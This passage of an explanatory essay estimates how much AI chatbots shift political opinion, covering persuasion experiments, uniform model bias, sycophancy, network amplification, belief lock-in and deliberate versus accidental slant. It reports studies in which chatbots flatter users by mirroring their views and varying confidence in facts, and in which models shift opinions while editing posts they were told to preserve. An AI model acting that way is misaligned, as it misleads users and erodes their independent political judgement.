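Neither shift would change many votes. If opinions were spread evenly along the scale, about 2% of the 210 would start less than 2 points below the midpoint, so the larger shift would move about four people from against to in favour. That would change the margin by 0.8 percentage points, enough to decide only a very close referendum.

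The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their earlier values. Except where noted, it assumes everyone is pushed in the same direction.

| Input | Value in the example | Plausible range | Change in group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who ask | 21% | 1% to 44% | 0.02 to 0.88 points |
| Shift per person | 5 points | 0 to 9.4 points | 0 to 0.79 points |
| Share of the change that lasts | 40% | 36% to 57% | 0.38 to 0.60 points |
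| Direction | All one way | Evenly split to all one way | 0 to 0.42 points |

The 44% is an upper bound, from Verasight's survey, on the share of US adults who ever use chatbots to inform themselves about politics. The 1% is a guess at how few might ask about one particular issue. The 57% comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). In one of its experiments, on lower college fees for illegal immigrants, 57% of the chatbot's effect on an average of three related questions remained five weeks later. But the chatbot's effect on the share of people who agreed with the policy itself fell from about 13 percentage points to 5, so only 38% of that effect remained.

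The number of people who ask matters most to the total effect because it varies more than the other inputs, and doubling any input doubles the total. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes this argument about online content in general. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

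The 5-point shift is the least certain input, because most experiments told the chatbot to persuade people and ordinary chatbots aren't told to do so. As Tappin points out in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, the estimate also depends on what people would have done without a chatbot. In the UK knowledge study, people's views shifted about as much after a web search as after using a chatbot. If a search would have moved these voters 4 points in the same direction, switching to a chatbot adds only 1 point each, and the change in the group average falls from 0.42 to 0.08 points.

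### Whether chatbots push the same way

A few companies run the chatbots that most people use. If those chatbots all lean the same way, their effects on users won't cancel out, unlike those of newspapers with opposite leanings, which partly do.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had nine models from five families, including GPT, Llama and Qwen, draft and improve social media posts on contested topics. Despite instructions to preserve the writer's meaning, the models shifted the opinions in the posts, mostly in the same direction across families. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest this may be because the models learned from much of the same internet text. Some of the shift may come from a general habit of sounding positive rather than from a political leaning. When improving posts, Google's Gemma moved opinions in favour of every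 topic except atheism, and the topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump.

In a March 2026 Financial Times analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch found that Grok nudged users towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left. All four drew people away from the extremes.

In UnHerd (2026), James Rosen-Birch objects that the "users" were language models, and that the analysis assumed each one's final opinion would be 80% their own view and 20% the chatbot's. The second objection is serious, because mixing 20% of a moderate answer into an extreme view will always make it less extreme. The analysis therefore can't show how far a chatbot moves anyone, though it may show which way each chatbot leans. Rosen-Birch also says the analysis ignores sycophancy, but Burn-Murdoch reports that the pattern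 held after accounting for it.

Sycophancy could push users' political views further apart without changing the average view. *AI Pandering* (2026) describes conversations in which AI-driven personas with different politics talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved towards the persona's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on whom they seemed to be talking to. The use of AI personas instead of people matters less here because the study tested the chatbots' behaviour.

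Suppose half of the 210 voters start in favour of votes at 16 and half against, and a sycophantic chatbot moves each of them 5 points further towards their own side. After this effect partly fades, the two halves are 4 points further apart than when they started, but the average hasn't changed, so a researcher who tracked only the average would report no effect.

### When users influence other people

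The worked example assumes that the other 790 voters don't move, but some of them will talk to people who asked a chatbot. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled a social network in which an AI edits people's posts. At each step, a person's opinion becomes a weighted average of their starting opinion and the edited opinions they see from others. In the simplest version, everyone uses the AI and everyone is equally stubborn, and the average opinion ends up shifting by a multiple of the bias that one round of editing introduces:

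$$\text{multiplier} = \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)}$$

Here λ is the weight people give to their starting opinion, and *m* is how much of the writer's opinion survives the editing. If λ is 0.3 and *m* is 0.9, the multiplier is 0.7 ÷ 0.37, or about 1.9.

In simulations on a real Twitter network, where the AI edited every post by 60% of users, the shift reached 8.9 times the one-off bias. In the simple version of the model, a multiplier that high requires people to give their starting opinion at most about a tenth of the weight. Few people with a settled view on immigration are that easily swayed, though a student with no view on votes at 16 might be. Multiplying the 0.42 by 8.9 would also be wrong, because in this model the AI adds its bias every time people communicate, not just in one conversation.

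Networks can spread corrections too. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) is evidence that the same kind of influence can make people's beliefs more accurate.

### Feedback between models and users

Companies train chatbots partly on what users write and prefer, and those users may already have taken some of their views from a chatbot. Qiu, He and colleagues argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that this loop could entrench a population's beliefs. Suppose a student tells a chatbot that lowering the voting age to 16 would raise turnout, the company trains the next version on such messages, and the new version tells the student the same thing. The student takes this as independent confirmation, although their own opinion helped shape the answer.

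In their mathematical model, *N* − 1 users and one chatbot all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. The chatbot gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the chatbot's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group settles on a false answer if:

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. But a chatbot with millions of users can hardly give each of them a tenth of the weight it gives its other information, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person tends to shrink as a group grows. If the 100 users share a total weight of 1, each gets 0.01, and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means users must trust the chatbot more than they trust themselves. The danger therefore depends heavily on how much people defer to the chatbot.

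Qiu and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 Nano to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an "authority" that drew its views from the group. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. The results of such simulations can depend on which model plays the people. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026), simulated people played by Llama mostly drifted towards agreement, while those played by Gemma hardly changed their minds in 100 rounds.

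The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of messages that about 167,000 people sent to ChatGPT models through another website. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the messages fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. By the researchers' main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. When they followed individual heavy users, all six estimates pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

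Even a clear fall in the variety of concepts would not prove that opinions had narrowed. Two students on opposite sides of the voting-age debate would both write about maturity, turnout and rights, so they could look similar on a measure of concepts. Variety would also fall if thousands of people started asking about the same election, even if nobody changed their mind.

Related research is mostly about text. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites studies that found models' answers vary less than human writing or simple web search results, mainly because of the later stages of training. Research cited in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) found that AI help can make people's writing and ideas more alike. Students who write alike may still disagree, but if every essay in a class uses the same three arguments about votes at 16, students won't learn any other arguments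 from each other's essays.

### Small leanings over years of schooling

A student might use the same chatbot from age 13 to 18. According to *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), researchers have generally assumed that the effects of partisan news fade after one exposure but build up over many. If chatbots work the same way, the total effect depends on what later happens to the part of each effect that remains after the initial fading.

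Suppose a chatbot moves a student 1 point in the same direction every month for five years. If 40% of the accumulated shift survives each month, the total levels off at 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …, or about 1.7 points. If each month's shift instead fades to 40% of its original size and stays there, the student ends up 24 points from where they started. A follow-up after four or five weeks can't distinguish these two cases. The second total is probably too high, because an argument should have less effect the tenth time a student hears it, but researchers would have to follow students for years to find out.

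Deferring to chatbots could do harm that no average would show. A student who takes verdicts from a chatbot gets less of the practice that Hills thinks moral understanding requires. Deference also makes it easier to change many people's views at once. If the 210 voters all adopted the same chatbot's verdict, they would contribute one judgement between them, and an update to the model could reverse it for everyone.

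There is little evidence yet about how chatbots affect reasoning in the long term. Nautilus' *AI Might Not Harm Us in the Way You Think* notes that it is too soon to measure lasting effects, and that researchers would struggle to find a comparison group who had never used chatbots. It also describes research by a scientist named Gilbert suggesting that storing information on a screen instead of remembering it isn't necessarily harmful and can free the mind for other things. That seems right when a student looks up turnout figures, but it is less reassuring when the student relies on the chatbot to weigh the arguments.

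### Why the total may stay small

People decide what to ask a chatbot. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it which kinds of Republican he would and wouldn't vote for, and raised immigration himself because his views on it were further left. ChatGPT didn't choose his criteria, though a chatbot can still influence someone like him through the facts it selects.

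Most people also don't want to discuss politics with a chatbot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues advertised such conversations on Meta's platforms and offered $1 to anyone who had one. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 wrote at least two messages. The researchers estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign adverts. That comparison assumes that chatbots are as persuasive in real life as in a survey, but that adverts are only 1% as persuasive. The median estimate for adverts from the experts they consulted was 14%, which would reduce the cost of adverts to about $7 per persuaded voter.

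This is good evidence against the fear that campaigns could use chatbots to persuade whole electorates. It is less relevant to the companies that run popular chatbots, which don't have to pay for students' attention because students already come to them with questions.

In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Nyhan, Pan and colleagues expect that most people will keep consuming little political news and that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve. A change of view on one issue also may not spread to others. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who argued for their own side against an AI softened their position and thought better of their opponents, but their views on three other issues didn't change.

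Some of the influence will be good. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) reports an experiment in which conversations with ChatGPT made people less certain of false political beliefs, and 29% switched to a more accurate one. Goel distinguishes correcting a false belief about immigrants and crime from changing someone's view that there is too much immigration, a view that may rest on values. The AI Security Institute sees little sign in the UK knowledge study that chatbots are causing a widespread loss of political knowledge.

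Rival sources can also correct a chatbot's errors, provided they survive. *Your AI butler will serve you "factslop"*, an opinion piece from the Reuters Institute, argues that AI answers will starve many of the institutions that produce reliable information. If so, experiments that compare chatbots with today's web searches will become less reassuring, since both tools depend on the same reporting.

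For now, the evidence better supports small effects from single conversations than a large shift in public opinion. The long-term effects are still uncertain, mainly because the relevant studies haven't lasted long enough to measure them.

### Deliberate and unintended influence

The same political leaning can be deliberate or accidental. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined the button on X that asks Grok to explain a post. They used the company's published instructions to have Grok comment on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok's comments supported the anti-abortion posts more often, by an estimated 24 percentage points.

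The researchers then removed the four guidelines in the instructions one at a time. The bias was no longer statistically significant without the one that asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". This traces the bias to a choice the company made, but it doesn't show that anyone at X wanted Grok to favour one side on abortion. Someone could have written the guideline without testing how it would affect posts on that subject.

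To show intent, investigators would need evidence of what people knew and wanted.

| Possible source | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| A company steering users on purpose | Internal messages that name a political goal, or a decision to keep an instruction after tests revealed its slant |
| A state | Official orders to developers, or a network of state-run sites publishing material for chatbots to absorb |
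| A campaign | Contracts, payment records or hidden instructions that tell a chatbot which side to argue |
| Unintended leaning | A similar slant in rival companies' models that remains when researchers remove the instructions, with no sign that anyone asked for it |

State-backed campaigns, including Russian ones, already use AI to flood the internet with propaganda, according to SEE Check, which warns that they could also manipulate what chatbots learn. If that worked, the state would have intended the resulting slant, even though the company that made the chatbot had not. Finding the same slant in several companies' models would therefore not prove that it was an accident, so researchers would also have to trace where the training text came from.

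Campaigns are easier to identify when they contact voters directly. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that some American campaigns in the 2026 midterms experimented with AI text messages to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them. Opposing campaigns might not cancel each other out, even with equal budgets. In their 2026 comparison of chatbots with campaign adverts, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were substantially more persuasive when they argued for the Democratic position than for the Republican one, though on only two issues.

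Outsiders can run tests like the one on Grok only when a company publishes its instructions. European law only partly makes up for this. Tsirtsis and colleagues note that the AI Act's high-risk rules on elections cover systems intended to influence votes, so a general chatbot with an unintended leaning would probably fall outside them. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that cause seriously harmful decisions people "would not have otherwise taken". Tappin points out that neither the Act nor its guidelines specify what a chatbot's influence should be compared with, so a regulator could reach different conclusions about the same chatbot depending on whether the comparison is a web search, a different chatbot or no information at all.
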